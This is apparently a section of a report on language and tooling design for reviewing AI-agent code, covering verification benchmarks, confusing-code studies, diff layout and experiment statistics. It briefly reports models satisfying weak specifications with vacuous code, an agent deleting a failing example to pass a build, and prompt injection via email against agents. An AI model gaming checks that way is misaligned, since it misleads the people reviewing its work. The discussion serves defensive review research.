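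The experiments used only fifteen functions in total, so they can't show how often AI reviewers miss such rules in practice. Test scenarios caught every bug, but whoever planted the bugs knew where they were, so the scenarios were almost certain to catch them. The second experiment produced more informative evidence by accident, because the functions' descriptions originally stated the correct conventions and Zietsman had to replace them when Claude compared the code with them. A sentence beside a function that states the convention may therefore help an AI reviewer even if no tool enforces it. The shop's rounding rule needs such a sentence more than any of the rules in the table, because nobody has published it for a model to learn.

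### Weak and empty specifications

A specification can look complete and still allow incorrect code. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether models can write code that provably meets a given specification, includes a function meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be sorted and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the input and occurred once in the result. One model wrote code that returned an empty list for every input. An empty list is sorted, and because it contains no numbers, both sides of "exactly when" are false for every number, so the proof succeeded. The file also contained an example that would have ruled out this answer, but only as a comment.

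Some verified code has no specification of its result. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for a benchmark of small tasks, using a method from earlier research. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those accepted had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved that they were well formed and would finish, not that they gave the right answer. Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. The model was imitating the example in its prompt, which has no postcondition either. Most of the programs were probably still right, since about 93 per cent passed the benchmark's basic tests.

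In Vempaty and colleagues' system, every verified part must refer to its specification. On two Rust benchmarks, 11 and 15 per cent of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, though faults in the translation or the tests may explain some of this. On the benchmark with the higher failure rate, 6,870 attempts produced 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the tests. Only 535 of these (7.8 per cent of all attempts) also had specifications that passed the benchmark's checks, one of which runs the postcondition on right and wrong answers. Vempaty and colleagues cite lower rates for other systems, 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.9 per cent for Opus 4.7, but those systems worked under different conditions.

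Models do much better when somebody else supplies the specification. On DafnyBench, where models restore the missing hints that a proof needs, the best result for a single model rose from about 68 to about 89 per cent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). On the vericoding benchmark, which has more than 12,000 problems, models write the code too. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports a success rate of 27 per cent for Lean, the hardest of the benchmark's three languages, when the benchmark came out in 2025. Open-weight models, at least, do worse when they start from plain descriptions. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), five of seven such models produced no verified program for any of 11 problems, and the best succeeded on 6.

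An easy way to catch a weak specification is to test it on wrong answers. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote postconditions so weak that Dafny verified the code anyway, and test cases exposed them. In a few cases, the researchers needed tests that were supposed to fail. For three items at $1.03, the specification of `euroTotal` should reject totals of 0 and 264. The law about combined prices would accept 0.

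### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents*, applies specifications to an agent's planned actions. The agent first writes its whole plan as a structured list of tool calls. A verifier checks the plan against a set of rules, and the plan runs only if it passes. For an email assistant, one rule might forbid putting the content of fetched mail in a message addressed outside the company. Instructions hidden in an email can't add a step, because the plan is written before the agent fetches the email. If a misleading tool description or a malicious user gets a forbidden step into the plan, the verifier rejects it. A similar rule about account numbers would catch defect A.

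Meijer offers no measurements, and he acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's usefulness. He also expects teams to keep some checks while the plan runs.

His best example concerns a weak postcondition. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the plan's postcondition is that both files are gone. A plan that deletes every text file satisfies it. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. He adds one to the deletion tool, so that files that don't match the requested pattern remain, and writes that the bad plan then fails to verify. As printed, though, it still passes. The tool now promises more than before, and the bad plan still removes both files. The plan's own postcondition needs the extra clause:

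```
after the plan:  foo.txt and bar.txt are gone
                 every other file is as it was before
```

If an expert can leave this gap in an example with two files, reviewers should expect to find it in longer specifications.

### How well people judge specifications

Reviewers may still miss an error in the stated behaviour. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with postconditions written by older GPT models. Anyone who could read Python could probably understand most of the postconditions. The participants could assume that each function was correct and had to decide whether its postcondition was correct too. They correctly judged 74 per cent of the correct postconditions and 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases,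 and the researchers found no sign that experience helped.

Suppose an agent writes 100 postconditions, 10 of them incorrect, and reviewers perform like these participants. They would approve 67 of the 90 correct postconditions and 5 of the 10 incorrect ones. About 7 per cent of the approved postconditions would then be incorrect, compared with 10 per cent before the review, and the reviewers would have rejected 23 correct ones.

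Participants did no better overall with comments that explained the postcondition. When a comment left out part of the condition, they did worse than with an exact comment, but were more confident than with no comment. The one-line descriptions in Aver's functions could mislead reviewers in the same way.

Some postconditions were easier to judge than others. For a function that returned the elements two lists share, only 10 per cent of participants noticed that the postcondition wrongly kept duplicates. In a follow-up with ten programmers, people did better when they could compare the postcondition with the documentation clause by clause. Participants in the main experiment also tended to do better on postconditions with arithmetic equalities than on those with an "if … then" structure. An example such as the one with 263 may therefore be easier to judge than a law, though the experiment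 didn't compare the two.

### Who should write the specification

An agent that sees the finished code is a poor choice for writing the specification, because it may describe the defects as intended behaviour. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that only about a quarter of incorrect programs received a valid specification that matched the requirement. When a specification wrongly accepted a faulty program, the cause was more often that the code had misled the model than that the specification was too weak. A model that works from a written description can find some defects. *Intent Formalization* reports that postconditions generated from such descriptions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

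People can also state conditions in plain language and have a model translate them into checks, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) proposes. The translation must not assume that the code already meets the condition, since a model could then change the condition to match the code. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which practitioners said generating test scenarios from written requests often saved a full day per feature. But people then have to judge scenarios instead of writing them, and the results of Kaufman and colleagues are a reason to worry about that.

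We would ask someone who knows the rule, such as the accountant, for a few examples with real numbers, which they can copy from old invoices without reading any code. An agent that has not seen the implementation would then draft the contracts and laws, and a tool would test the draft against the examples and reject it if it contradicts any of them. The reviewer would still have to read the drafts that pass.

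### Checks on a healthcare platform

Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software and could not have reviewed the code. She approved each proposed feature, tried it in a private copy of the system and decided what went live. A separate agent reviewed every change without seeing the conversation that produced it. Confirmed problems were turned into tests where possible.

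The researchers compared the accumulated checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is a good result for checks that grew largely out of incidents, although covering an item doesn't guarantee that the platform is safe from it. Ferris and Bonilla don't count the defects the reviewing agents caught or missed, and those agents used the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code.

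The clearest failures concerned things the operator couldn't see for herself. Besides the audit that stopped without reporting a failure, several monitors checked that backup steps had run but not that a usable backup existed. Like a weak postcondition, these checks could pass even when the result was wrong. Another monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform. Ferris and Bonilla recommend asking whether a check observes the outcome itself, whether it ran, whether missing results stay visible, and whether a wrong result can trigger harmful action.

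"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator said. She checked her tests by recreating a failure on purpose and confirming that the right test failed. A reviewer can do the same with a `verify` block by having an agent make the code round each price again and checking whether the block fails. If the block contains only the example with one item at $10, it will still pass.

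## Choosing syntax and the form of changes

Reviewers read specifications, signatures and function bodies as text, and people can misread a line even when it has only one possible meaning. Experiments have identified some kinds of lines that people misread, and a language designer can start with those.

### Small patterns that programmers misread

In C, `printf("%d", 013)` prints 11, because a leading zero means the number is in base eight. In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues tested how often patterns like this mislead people. They took 19 candidate patterns from winning entries in a contest for confusing C programs and wrote three pairs of very short programs for each. Both programs in a pair had the same output, but one contained the pattern and the other a plainer equivalent, such as `11` instead of `013`.

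The researchers then asked 73 people to work out by hand what the programs would print. According to the study's web page, *Existence Experiment*, most were students, and all had at least three months' experience with C or C++. The variables had names like `V1`, so participants had to rely on the code alone.

Fifteen of the 19 patterns caused significantly more mistakes than their equivalents. The table shows nine of them, each with a rule that a designer could adopt against it:

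| Pattern | Example | Effect size | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in another base | `013` | 0.60 | Require a visible prefix, as in `0o13` |
| Assignment used as a value | `a = b = 3` | 0.42 | Give assignments no value |
| Logic used as control flow | `a && f();` | 0.41 | Require `if` |
| Variable changed inside an expression | `a = b++` | 0.34 | Allow `b++` only on its own line |
| Type conversion | `(double)(3/2)` | 0.29 | Use a separate symbol for whole-number division |
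| Conditional operator | `b = (a==3) ? 2 : b` | 0.23 | Leave it out |
| Operator precedence | `2 - 4 / 2` | 0.14 | Require brackets |
| Omitted braces | `if (a) f(); g();` | 0.14 | Require braces |
| Number used as a condition | `if (4 % 2)` | 0.10 | Accept only true or false |

The share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower with the pattern than without it in the top row, and 10 points lower in the bottom row. Some of these patterns are accepted by reputable style guides. The Linux and NASA guides, for example, allow omitted braces.

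In a second experiment, 43 people worked through larger programs from the same contest. They were five times as likely to get the whole output right when the researchers had removed the patterns from the code. Everyday code would benefit less because it contains fewer of them, but *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) still reports an average of one every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects. At that rate, a 61-line pull request, the recent median at the company that doubled its output, would contain two or three.

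The main result has also held in other languages. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) repeated the experiment with 132 students and 14 patterns. Participants gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of the programs with a pattern and 13 per cent of those without. Seven patterns had a significant effect on their own, but the estimates are very rough because there were so few answers for each. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) cites a Python experiment that found similar effects.

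Langhout and Aniche also left out seven of the C patterns because they found no Java equivalent. For instance, Java's compiler rejects `if (4 % 2)` because a condition has to be true or false. (They also listed assignments used as values, although Java accepts `a = b = 3`.) When a language excludes a pattern, reviewers don't need to know about it.

Professionals make far fewer of these mistakes. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (2020), Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues had 14 programmers explain their reasoning while they worked through eight programs each. The five students got 14 of 40 answers wrong, and the nine professionals got 3 of 72 wrong. Only 10 of the 17 errors came solely from the pattern the program was meant to test. Two students misjudged `0 && 1 || 2`, a test of precedence, because they didn't know that C counts 2 as true. Others reached the right answer by faulty reasoning,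 so error rates can also understate confusion.

Designers can't ignore the problem even when their reviewers are professionals, because an experienced programmer reviewing a new language is a beginner in it and will fill gaps in their knowledge from languages they already know. One student in the think-aloud study read `013` as 13 because he believed Python ignored the zero. If a new language borrows a symbol from a popular one, the symbol should keep its usual meaning.

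AI reviewers can misread some of the code that confuses people. In a small pilot reported in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) asked models to predict the output of C++ programs. ChatGPT got all five programs right when they used ordinary numbers, but only two of five when they used base eight. Operator precedence and `++` caused no such drop. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that a model's measured uncertainty about code rose in the places where programmers' brain activity indicated confusion. An AI reviewer therefore can't be relied on to catch a misleading number such as `013`, but a compiler that rejects numbers written this way will always catch it.

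### Names or positions

The programs in these experiments had meaningless variable names, but reviewers normally learn a lot from names. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt timed professional C# developers as they looked for a defect in code whose names were single letters, abbreviations or whole words. The developers were fastest with whole words, according to *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022).

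*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, by Schankin, Berger and Holt, reports an experiment in which 88 Java developers looked for a mistake in how some code behaved. They found it about 14 per cent faster when the code used longer, more descriptive names. The benefit was clear only for the more experienced developers, and it disappeared when the task was to find a syntax error. That limit matters little for review, because compilers already find syntax errors.

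The evidence on abbreviations is mixed. Experiments by Scanniello (2017) and others found no overall difference between abbreviated and full names when participants fixed faults. None of these studies tested code with no variable names, which is what Vera's designer chose.

According to the README of *Vera*, `@Int.0` is the most recent whole number that the code has bound to a position, and `@Int.1` is the one before. Here is a function that subtracts a fee from an amount, first in Aver and then in Vera:

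```
fn payout(amount: Int, fee: Int) -> Int
    amount - fee

public fn payout(@Int, @Int -> @Int)
  requires(true)
  ensures(@Int.result == @Int.1 - @Int.0)
  effects(pure)
{
  @Int.1 - @Int.0
}
```

If Vera binds inputs from left to right, the fee is the most recent input and therefore `@Int.0`. An agent that swaps the two numbers in Aver writes `fee - amount`, and the names make the mistake easy to see. In Vera, the same mistake is `@Int.0 - @Int.1`, which looks at least as natural as the correct version. If the agent also swaps them in the `ensures` line, the verifier will accept the function.

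The README's example function, `safe_divide`, returns `@Int.0 / @Int.1`. On the same assumption, `safe_divide(10, 2)` divides 2 by 10. The author may have intended this, but few people reading the function's name and body would expect it.

Referring to variables by position adds the same noise to diffs as a transpiler's numbered variables. If an agent adds an integer variable at the top of a function, the old `@Int.0` has to become `@Int.1` everywhere below it. If the agent forgets to renumber one, a line that the diff doesn't mark now refers to a different variable.

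Giving amounts and fees separate types would help, since the body could then read `@Amount.0 - @Fee.0`. But the types would then be serving as names, and they can't distinguish the values in a function that has two amounts. For code that people review, we would keep names, even if a model makes more mistakes with them. A compiler can catch many of those mistakes, such as undefined names.

### When more text helps the reader

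In *a language for agents*, Ronacher argues for keeping names, types, brackets and explicit conversions, even though removing them would help code fit in a model's context. Many languages are terse because their designers assumed that typing was laborious, so a reader often can't see the type of an expression without help from an editor. He writes that this is frustrating in pull request review, and that more code may be worth having if it leaves less ambiguity.

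Here is a function that computes a fee in cents, in an invented language that allows both styles:

```
fn fee(amount) = amount * rate / 100 || minimum

fn fee(amount: Cents) -> Cents
    percentage = roundDown(amount * settings.feePercent / 100)
    if percentage == 0
        then settings.minimumFee
        else percentage
```

To understand the short version, the reviewer has to know that division drops the remainder, that zero counts as false and that `||` then returns its right-hand side. They also have to find out where `rate` and `minimum` come from. The long version states all this explicitly, which makes it easier to see that the minimum is wrongly applied only when the percentage fee comes to exactly zero. With a rate of 3 per cent and a minimum of 50 cents, the fee is 50 cents on a 10-cent purchase but 3 cents on a one-dollar purchase. The short version has the same defect, but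 a reader could easily take `|| minimum` to mean "at least the minimum".

The long version has five lines instead of one. Reviewers don't have time to read five times as much text, so each extra line should give them information they would otherwise have to look up. Explicit types and visible rounding usually do, while a comment that repeats the code doesn't.

The model and the reviewer can see different layouts of the same code. Van de Wetering and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and others, which found that models don't benefit from indentation and line breaks as people do. A tool could strip the layout before a model reads the code and restore it for the reviewer. This works only if the layout doesn't affect what the code means, so a language with braces suits it better than one like Python. Ronacher, a Python developer, also finds that agents have trouble editing code whose indentation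 matters.

### Code that can be understood where it stands

Ronacher's main recommendation is local reasoning, which means that a reader can understand a piece of code without opening many other files. He bases it on his own experience with agents, which often load only a few files and search for the rest. A person reading a diff in a web browser is in much the same position, so the advice probably applies to human reviewers too.

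He praises Go because a name from another package nearly always carries the package's name, as in `context.Context`. He is wary of aliases, which give an imported function a different name, and the payment example shows why a reviewer should be too:

```python
from http import post as record                          # line 3, unchanged
record("https://stats.example/log", {"account": account})  # line 212, new
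```

This is defect A, the message to a second host, but the new line looks like an entry in a local log. The import isn't in the diff because it was already in the file. If the language banned aliases and required module prefixes, the line would have to begin with `http.post`.

Ronacher points out that people used macros, which generate code before the compiler runs, largely to avoid writing repetitive code, and this matters less when an agent writes it. Macros also make review harder, because a reviewer has to work out what code a macro call produces before checking it. Exceptions cause a similar problem, because an exception can leave a function at almost any call. A function that returns a `Result` shows the caller where a failure has to be handled, although the failure may still be handled badly.

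### One way to write each thing

Google's main argument for Go is that it offers few ways to write the same thing. Balahan and Seroter (2026), in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering*, argue that if a language offers a dozen ways to express something, models will mix them, and reviewers will have to work out the intent each time. Go has a small set of features and one standard format, so code looks much the same whoever wrote it. They therefore expect reviewers to find logic errors and vulnerabilities faster.

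Both work for Google, which develops Go, and they report no measurements of reviewers. Go does avoid many of the misread patterns in the table. It requires braces, has no conditional operator, does not allow an assignment to be used as a value, allows `b++` only as a separate statement, and requires conditions to be boolean. But `013` still means 11, and `float64(3/2)` is 1.

Uniform code may also have a drawback. Reviewers of human-written code take untidiness as a sign to slow down, and a language that makes all code look alike removes what is left of that signal. We would still choose uniformity, because the signal was already unreliable for agents' code. But all five defects in the payment example could be written in ordinary Go, so the main benefit of uniformity is that reviewers spend less effort on the notation and have more left for the logic.

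### Removing layout and renaming from diffs

Go's formatter, `gofmt`, rewrites any file in the standard layout. If every change goes through it, an agent can't hide one altered line among two hundred that it only re-indented. Correct indentation also prevents misreading. In the Java experiment, 17 of 33 answers were wrong when a program had neither braces nor indentation to show where a loop ended, but only 2 of 33 were wrong when it had braces but bad indentation.

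A formatter can also create noise of its own. `gofmt` aligns the types in a list of fields, so adding one long name moves the others:

```diff
 type Receipt struct {
-	ID    string
-	Total int
+	ID       string
+	Total    int
+	Currency string
 }
```

Only `Currency` is new, but the diff marks five lines. Ronacher recommends a syntax that needs little reformatting. For example, if every item in a multi-line list ends with a comma, including the last, adding an item to the end changes one line instead of two. A designer can test a format by making small edits to a large collection of programs and counting how many unrelated lines change. The compiler should also follow the Unicode Consortium's guidance on source code and reject text whose appearance might not match its meaning, for instance because it contains invisible characters that reverse its direction.

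Even a perfect format doesn't help with renaming. If an agent renames `fee` to `serviceFee`, every call to it appears in the diff. Jacquard avoids this by identifying code by a hash of its resolved structure. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and the structure is resolved once the compiler has worked out what each name refers to. In outline, a compiler can compute such a hash in four steps:

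1. Discard comments and layout.
2. Replace the names of inputs and local variables with their positions.
3. Replace each call to another function with that function's hash.
4. Compute the hash of the result.

```
hash(f) = H(body of f, with positions for local names
                       and hash(g) for every call to g)
```

The compiler uses positions, as in Vera, while people keep using names. A rename leaves every hash the same, so a review tool can list it on one line and leave out the calls. Mutually recursive functions have to be hashed together. Hashes can also spare reviewers from rereading a whole change after each correction, because a tool could compare the hashes before and after and show which functions are exactly as the reviewer last approved them.

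Because of step 3, when an agent edits `rate`, the hashes of `quote` and `printQuote` also change, since they contain the hash of `rate`. A tool therefore has to separate functions whose own code changed from those that only call something that changed. It can do this by recomputing each caller's hash with the old hash of `rate`. If the result matches the caller's old hash, nobody has edited that caller.

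A reviewer should still see changes to names and comments. Renaming `amountInCents` to `amountInEuros` doesn't change the hash, but the next person or agent to edit the function may believe the new name and multiply by 100. If the hash is the same, the code does the same thing as before, provided that its settings and the services it uses haven't changed, but it may be harder to understand.

### What the reviewer sees first

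Most review tools show a change file by file, often in alphabetical order. The order matters if reviewers' attention declines as they read, as it seems to when people answer a series of permission prompts. Reading a diff is a different task, but we would still avoid putting the most informative lines at the end of a long diff.

In a language with declared effects and examples beside the code, the compiler has what it needs to put those lines first. For the payment change, the top of the page could look like this:

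```
POLICY      + Http host "stats.example"
SIGNATURES  + fetchRate(account)               ! [Env.get, Http.get, Http.post]
            + chargeInEuros(account, prices)   ! [Env.get, Http.get, Http.post]
EXAMPLES    + one item at $10.00, rate 0.85    => €8.50
RENAMED       2 functions, no other change
BODIES        2 new
```

The reviewer sees at once that the change adds a host and that a function for looking up a rate takes an account number and posts something. The reviewer can also easily see that there is only one example, and that it doesn't cover a negative price (defect C) or an order with several items, which would reveal the rounding (D). `chargeInEuros` takes no payment identifier, which might prompt the reviewer to ask about retries (E). The copied environment (B) is harder to spot, because `Env.get` is legitimate here and only the body shows how much the function reads.

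The compiler should produce this list, since an agent that writes its own summary may leave out whatever it overlooked in the code. Removed lines need to be as prominent as added ones. An agent can make a build pass by deleting a failing example, and in an ordinary diff the deletion may appear several screens below the code that the example checked.

A list like this could also do harm if reviewers stop reading at the end of it. Those who continue may read the function bodies less critically after seeing a plausible specification, since programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment often accepted incorrect postconditions. One precaution is to show each body directly under its signature and examples, starting with the functions that gain an effect, so that the reviewer checks the code while its stated behaviour is still on the screen.

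## Testing whether a language helps its reviewers

Putting signatures and examples at the top of a change might help reviewers find more defects, or it might lead them to skip the code below. A designer can find out by giving two similar groups of reviewers the same changes, with the signatures and examples at the top for only one group, and counting the defects each group finds. The same experiment can test effect labels, capabilities or examples beside the code.

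Easier measures can't replace testing a language with reviewers. According to Aver (2026), the command `aver why` scores every function by whether it has a description, a `verify` block and recorded decisions. A team could use this to find undocumented code, but a function can score well even if its `verify` block accepts a charge of minus one. The score also doesn't depend on whether reviewers read the function or its documentation.

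### Choosing the changes

The changes should contain the kinds of defects that agents actually introduce. A team that has used agents for a year can trace each defect it has fixed to the change that introduced it, then put the defect back into a copy of the program from that time. This collection will overrepresent defects that caused visible trouble, because nobody fixed the others. To find less visible defects, the designer can give agents new requests and keep the patches that pass the agents' own tests but fail stricter ones. Shen and colleagues used Django patches of this kind, but many of their labels were open to doubt, so a person should confirm each defect.

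Each change should have at most one defect, so that finding one doesn't prompt a reviewer to reread the change and find another. The payment example would become five separate changes. Some changes should have no defect. Otherwise reviewers will soon guess that every change has one, and the experiment can't measure how often they object to sound code.

The mix of defects in a test can determine how much a language appears to help reviewers. Suppose effect labels raise recall from 50 to 90 per cent on defects like the message to a second host (A) and make no difference to any others. If one defect in five is like A, overall recall rises only from 50 to 58 per cent. A test that used only defects like A would show a gain of 40 points, which readers could easily mistake for the gain they would see at work. We would report recall separately for each kind of defect and weight it by how often that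 kind occurs in practice.

### Writing the two versions

Comparing Aver with Python would help a team choose between them, but it couldn't show which feature made the difference, because the two languages differ in their effect labels, their loops, the length of their programs and how many people know them. To test the labels alone, the designer can show one group of reviewers ordinary Aver and another group the same files without the `! [...]` lines. Those edited files must also omit descriptions that give the same information, such as "no network, no disk".

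Both versions should pass the same tests, and the defect should have the same consequence in each. This isn't always possible. In a capability language, for example, defect A may not compile, so no reviewer would see it. The designer should count such defects separately, as caught by the compiler. But an agent whose code doesn't compile will write something else, perhaps adding a general network connection to the function's inputs. A fair test has to include whatever the agent writes next, since the reviewer would receive that code.

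### Assigning reviewers and limiting the time

Experimenters should assign each reviewer a version at random. If reviewers choose for themselves, those who like strict languages will probably choose the strict version, and they may be better reviewers to begin with. With few participants, it helps to group them by experience first and randomize within each group.

Most participants won't know the language, so both groups need the same training and a short quiz before they start. They also need identical instructions. In the experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, asking reviewers to pay attention to security made a very large difference, so one extra sentence in one group's instructions could affect the results more than the feature being tested.

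Both groups should have the same time limit for each change. At 200 lines an hour, a 61-line change takes about 18 minutes to review. If the labels lengthen it to 70 lines, the limit should still be 18 minutes, because reviewers' working hours don't increase when programs get longer. Participants should be free to finish early, and the researcher should record when they finish.

### Scoring the reports

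The three main scores are recall, false alarms and minutes per change. A report should count as a find only if it identifies where the defect is and explains what goes wrong there. Otherwise a reviewer could score by writing "check the network calls" on every change. Scorers have to investigate unexpected reports before counting them as false alarms, because some may describe real defects that nobody planted.

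Shorter reviews help even if recall stays the same. At the company that doubled its output, developers wrote about 44 pull requests a month each. A language feature that cut each review from 18 minutes to 12 would save more than four hours a month for a developer who reviews as many pull requests as they write.

The scorers should not know which version a reviewer saw, and the designer should test the scoring method before using it. Kwon (2026) reports in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that the first round of hand scoring recorded findings for four runs whose answers were empty. Kwon then rebuilt the method and tested it on a mix of fabricated and real findings. It rejected all 12 fabricated findings and none of the 12 real ones.

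Kwon also warns that a review tool can lower its false-alarm rate by discarding every finding that looks doubtful, and the report won't show how many of the discarded findings were real.

### How many judgements are enough

A judgement here means one reviewer's verdict on one change with a defect, which counts as either found or missed. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is:

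```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²
```

`p1` and `p2` are the recall without and with the feature. The 1.96 keeps the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 50 to 70 per cent:

```
n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 90
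```

The researcher therefore needs about 90 judgements in each group, or 180 in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

| Recall without the feature | Recall with it | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 17 |
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 |
| 50% | 60% | 384 |
| 50% | 58% | 605 |

The top row is the gain from effect labels on defects like A in the example above, and the bottom row is their overall gain. A small team could show that labels help with the defects they are meant for, but would struggle to measure the overall benefit directly. This is another reason to test each kind of defect separately.

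A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Suppose that reviewers with the feature find 58 per cent of the defects, reviewers without it find 52 per cent, and each group makes 90 judgements. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse with the feature to 21 points better, so the result does not show that the feature is useless.

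### Why repeated judgements count for less

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent. A researcher who has recruited a professional for two hours will want more than one judgement from them. But some reviewers tend to find more defects than others, so a second judgement by the same person adds less information than one by someone new.

Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of judgements by a factor called the design effect:

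```
judgements needed = n × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]
```

Here `m` is the number of judgements per reviewer, and `ρ` is the correlation between judgements by the same person. It is 0 if one result says nothing about that reviewer's next result, and 1 if each reviewer finds either everything or nothing. If each person reviews four changes with a defect, and always in the same version, a test that needs 90 independent judgements per group grows as follows:

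| Correlation | Judgements per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 117 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 171 | 43 |
| 1 | 360 | 90 |

With two clean changes added, each session would take up to an hour and three quarters. A correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 would require recruiting 60 to 86 people. Recruiting that many is feasible, since Kaufman and colleagues had 86 participants and the two experiments by Braz and colleagues had about 150 each.

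The same problem arises with programs. If 86 people all review the same four changes, the researcher learns a lot about those four but little about the next one an agent writes, and adding more reviewers doesn't solve this.

Kwon compared several versions of an AI review process on eight cases, each with a planted defect, and ran each version three times per case. A version that looked at the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, while one that looked once found it in 14. If all the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance with a probability of 0.017, below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

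But the runs were far from independent. For 21 of the 32 combinations of case and version, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it. Counting by case, the version with two looks did better on five cases and equally well on three. If the second look made no difference, each of the five cases could have gone either way, like a coin toss. The probability that all five go the same way is:

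```
p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625
```

An exact test with the case as the unit gives the same p-value, so the result is no longer significant by the usual standard. Kwon also made four such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.25.

Running each case thirty times instead of three would help very little. As long as only five cases differ, the p-value can't fall below 0.0625, however clear the difference is on each of them. Six cases that all differed in the same direction would lower it to 0.031. Eight cases were too few to tell whether a second look helps, and Kwon estimates that the study needed 12 to 25.

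Researchers can learn more from each participant by showing them some changes in each version, because differences in skill then largely cancel out. But participants carry habits from one version to the other. Someone who has just seen `Http.post` in a signature may look for network requests in the next change too, even when its signature has no such label. Half the participants should therefore start with each version, and researchers should check whether the order affects the results.

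### Tests with people: Pvote and Obsidian

Some tests of this kind have had human participants, though none follows the whole procedure above. In 2007, Ka-Ping Yee had security experts review Pvote, a small voting program with deliberately planted bugs, written in a subset of Python restricted to make review easier. This is close to what a designer would want, but the experts had no version in ordinary Python to compare it with, so we can't tell how much of their success or failure was due to the restrictions and how much to their skill or the program's small size.

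The Obsidian study included a comparison, but its participants wrote code rather than reviewing it. Obsidian is a smart contract language whose compiler tracks who owns an asset and what state each object is in. In 2020, Michael Coblenz and colleagues compared it with Solidity, the most widely used smart contract language, in a study with 20 participants. The Obsidian users completed more of the tasks, while the Solidity users often introduced asset-handling bugs that Obsidian's compiler would have rejected.

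The participants were writing programs, so the study provides little evidence about how well they would have reviewed somebody else's. It does suggest that people can learn an unfamiliar set of compiler rules well enough to take part in an experiment. But a review experiment with ten people in each group and one judgement each would be too small to reliably detect even a rise in recall from 50 to 90 per cent.

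### Tests with AI reviewers: constrained Python and intent-trace

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) comes closest to this procedure, but its reviewer was a small AI model, Gemma 4 e4b. Winninger prepared two versions of a Python program of about 500 lines, with the same names and behaviour, and had 11 backdoors planted in it. The ordinary version followed loose conventions. The constrained version used precise types, strict automatic checks and immutable data, and kept pure functions separate from those with effects. In half of the tests, the reviewer could use a small tool that printed the signatures and documentation of functions and modules.

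| Code | Documentation tool | Backdoors found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 6 of 11 | 100% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 9 of 11 | 100% |
| Constrained | No | 9 of 11 | 88.9% |
| Constrained | Yes | 10 of 11 | 95.7% |

Recall rose from 54.5 to 90.9 per cent with both the constraints and the tool. The model found four more backdoors in total than in the plainest version, where it had missed only five, so the gain was nearly the largest possible. But if it lost none of its earlier finds, the coin-toss calculation for four extra finds gives 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, which is weaker evidence than the 0.0625 for Kwon's comparison.

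Three of the four extra finds were backdoors that broke a program-wide rule. The ordinary version kept these rules in a central file, while the constrained version put them in the documentation of the module the model was reviewing. Winninger acknowledges that this mixes the effect of the rules' location with the effect of the other constraints. We therefore take the experiment as a sign that rules belong next to the code they govern, which fits Zietsman's finding about descriptions of conventions. It is much weaker evidence for strict types or immutable data.

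The documentation tool alone did as well as the constraints, and it produced no false alarms. If a 200-line tool can help reviewers as much as a stricter language, most teams will prefer the tool because they can keep their existing code. Winninger suggests that the constrained version produced false alarms because the model raised more objections when it had more rules to check and no efficient way to look things up. People might react similarly to long contracts or lists of effects.

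The result also depended on the instructions. With an earlier prompt that asked for a single general review, the model found 5 of 8 backdoors in ordinary code without the tool and 4 of 8 in constrained code with it. The later instructions asked the model to check each function several times, each time for one question, such as whether the body matches the description or has an undeclared side effect. Winninger calls the findings preliminary and concludes that the way of reviewing matters as much as the code. An experimenter who tries several sets of instructions and reports only the best one could make almost any feature look good, so it is important to choose the instructions in a pilot and not change them afterwards.

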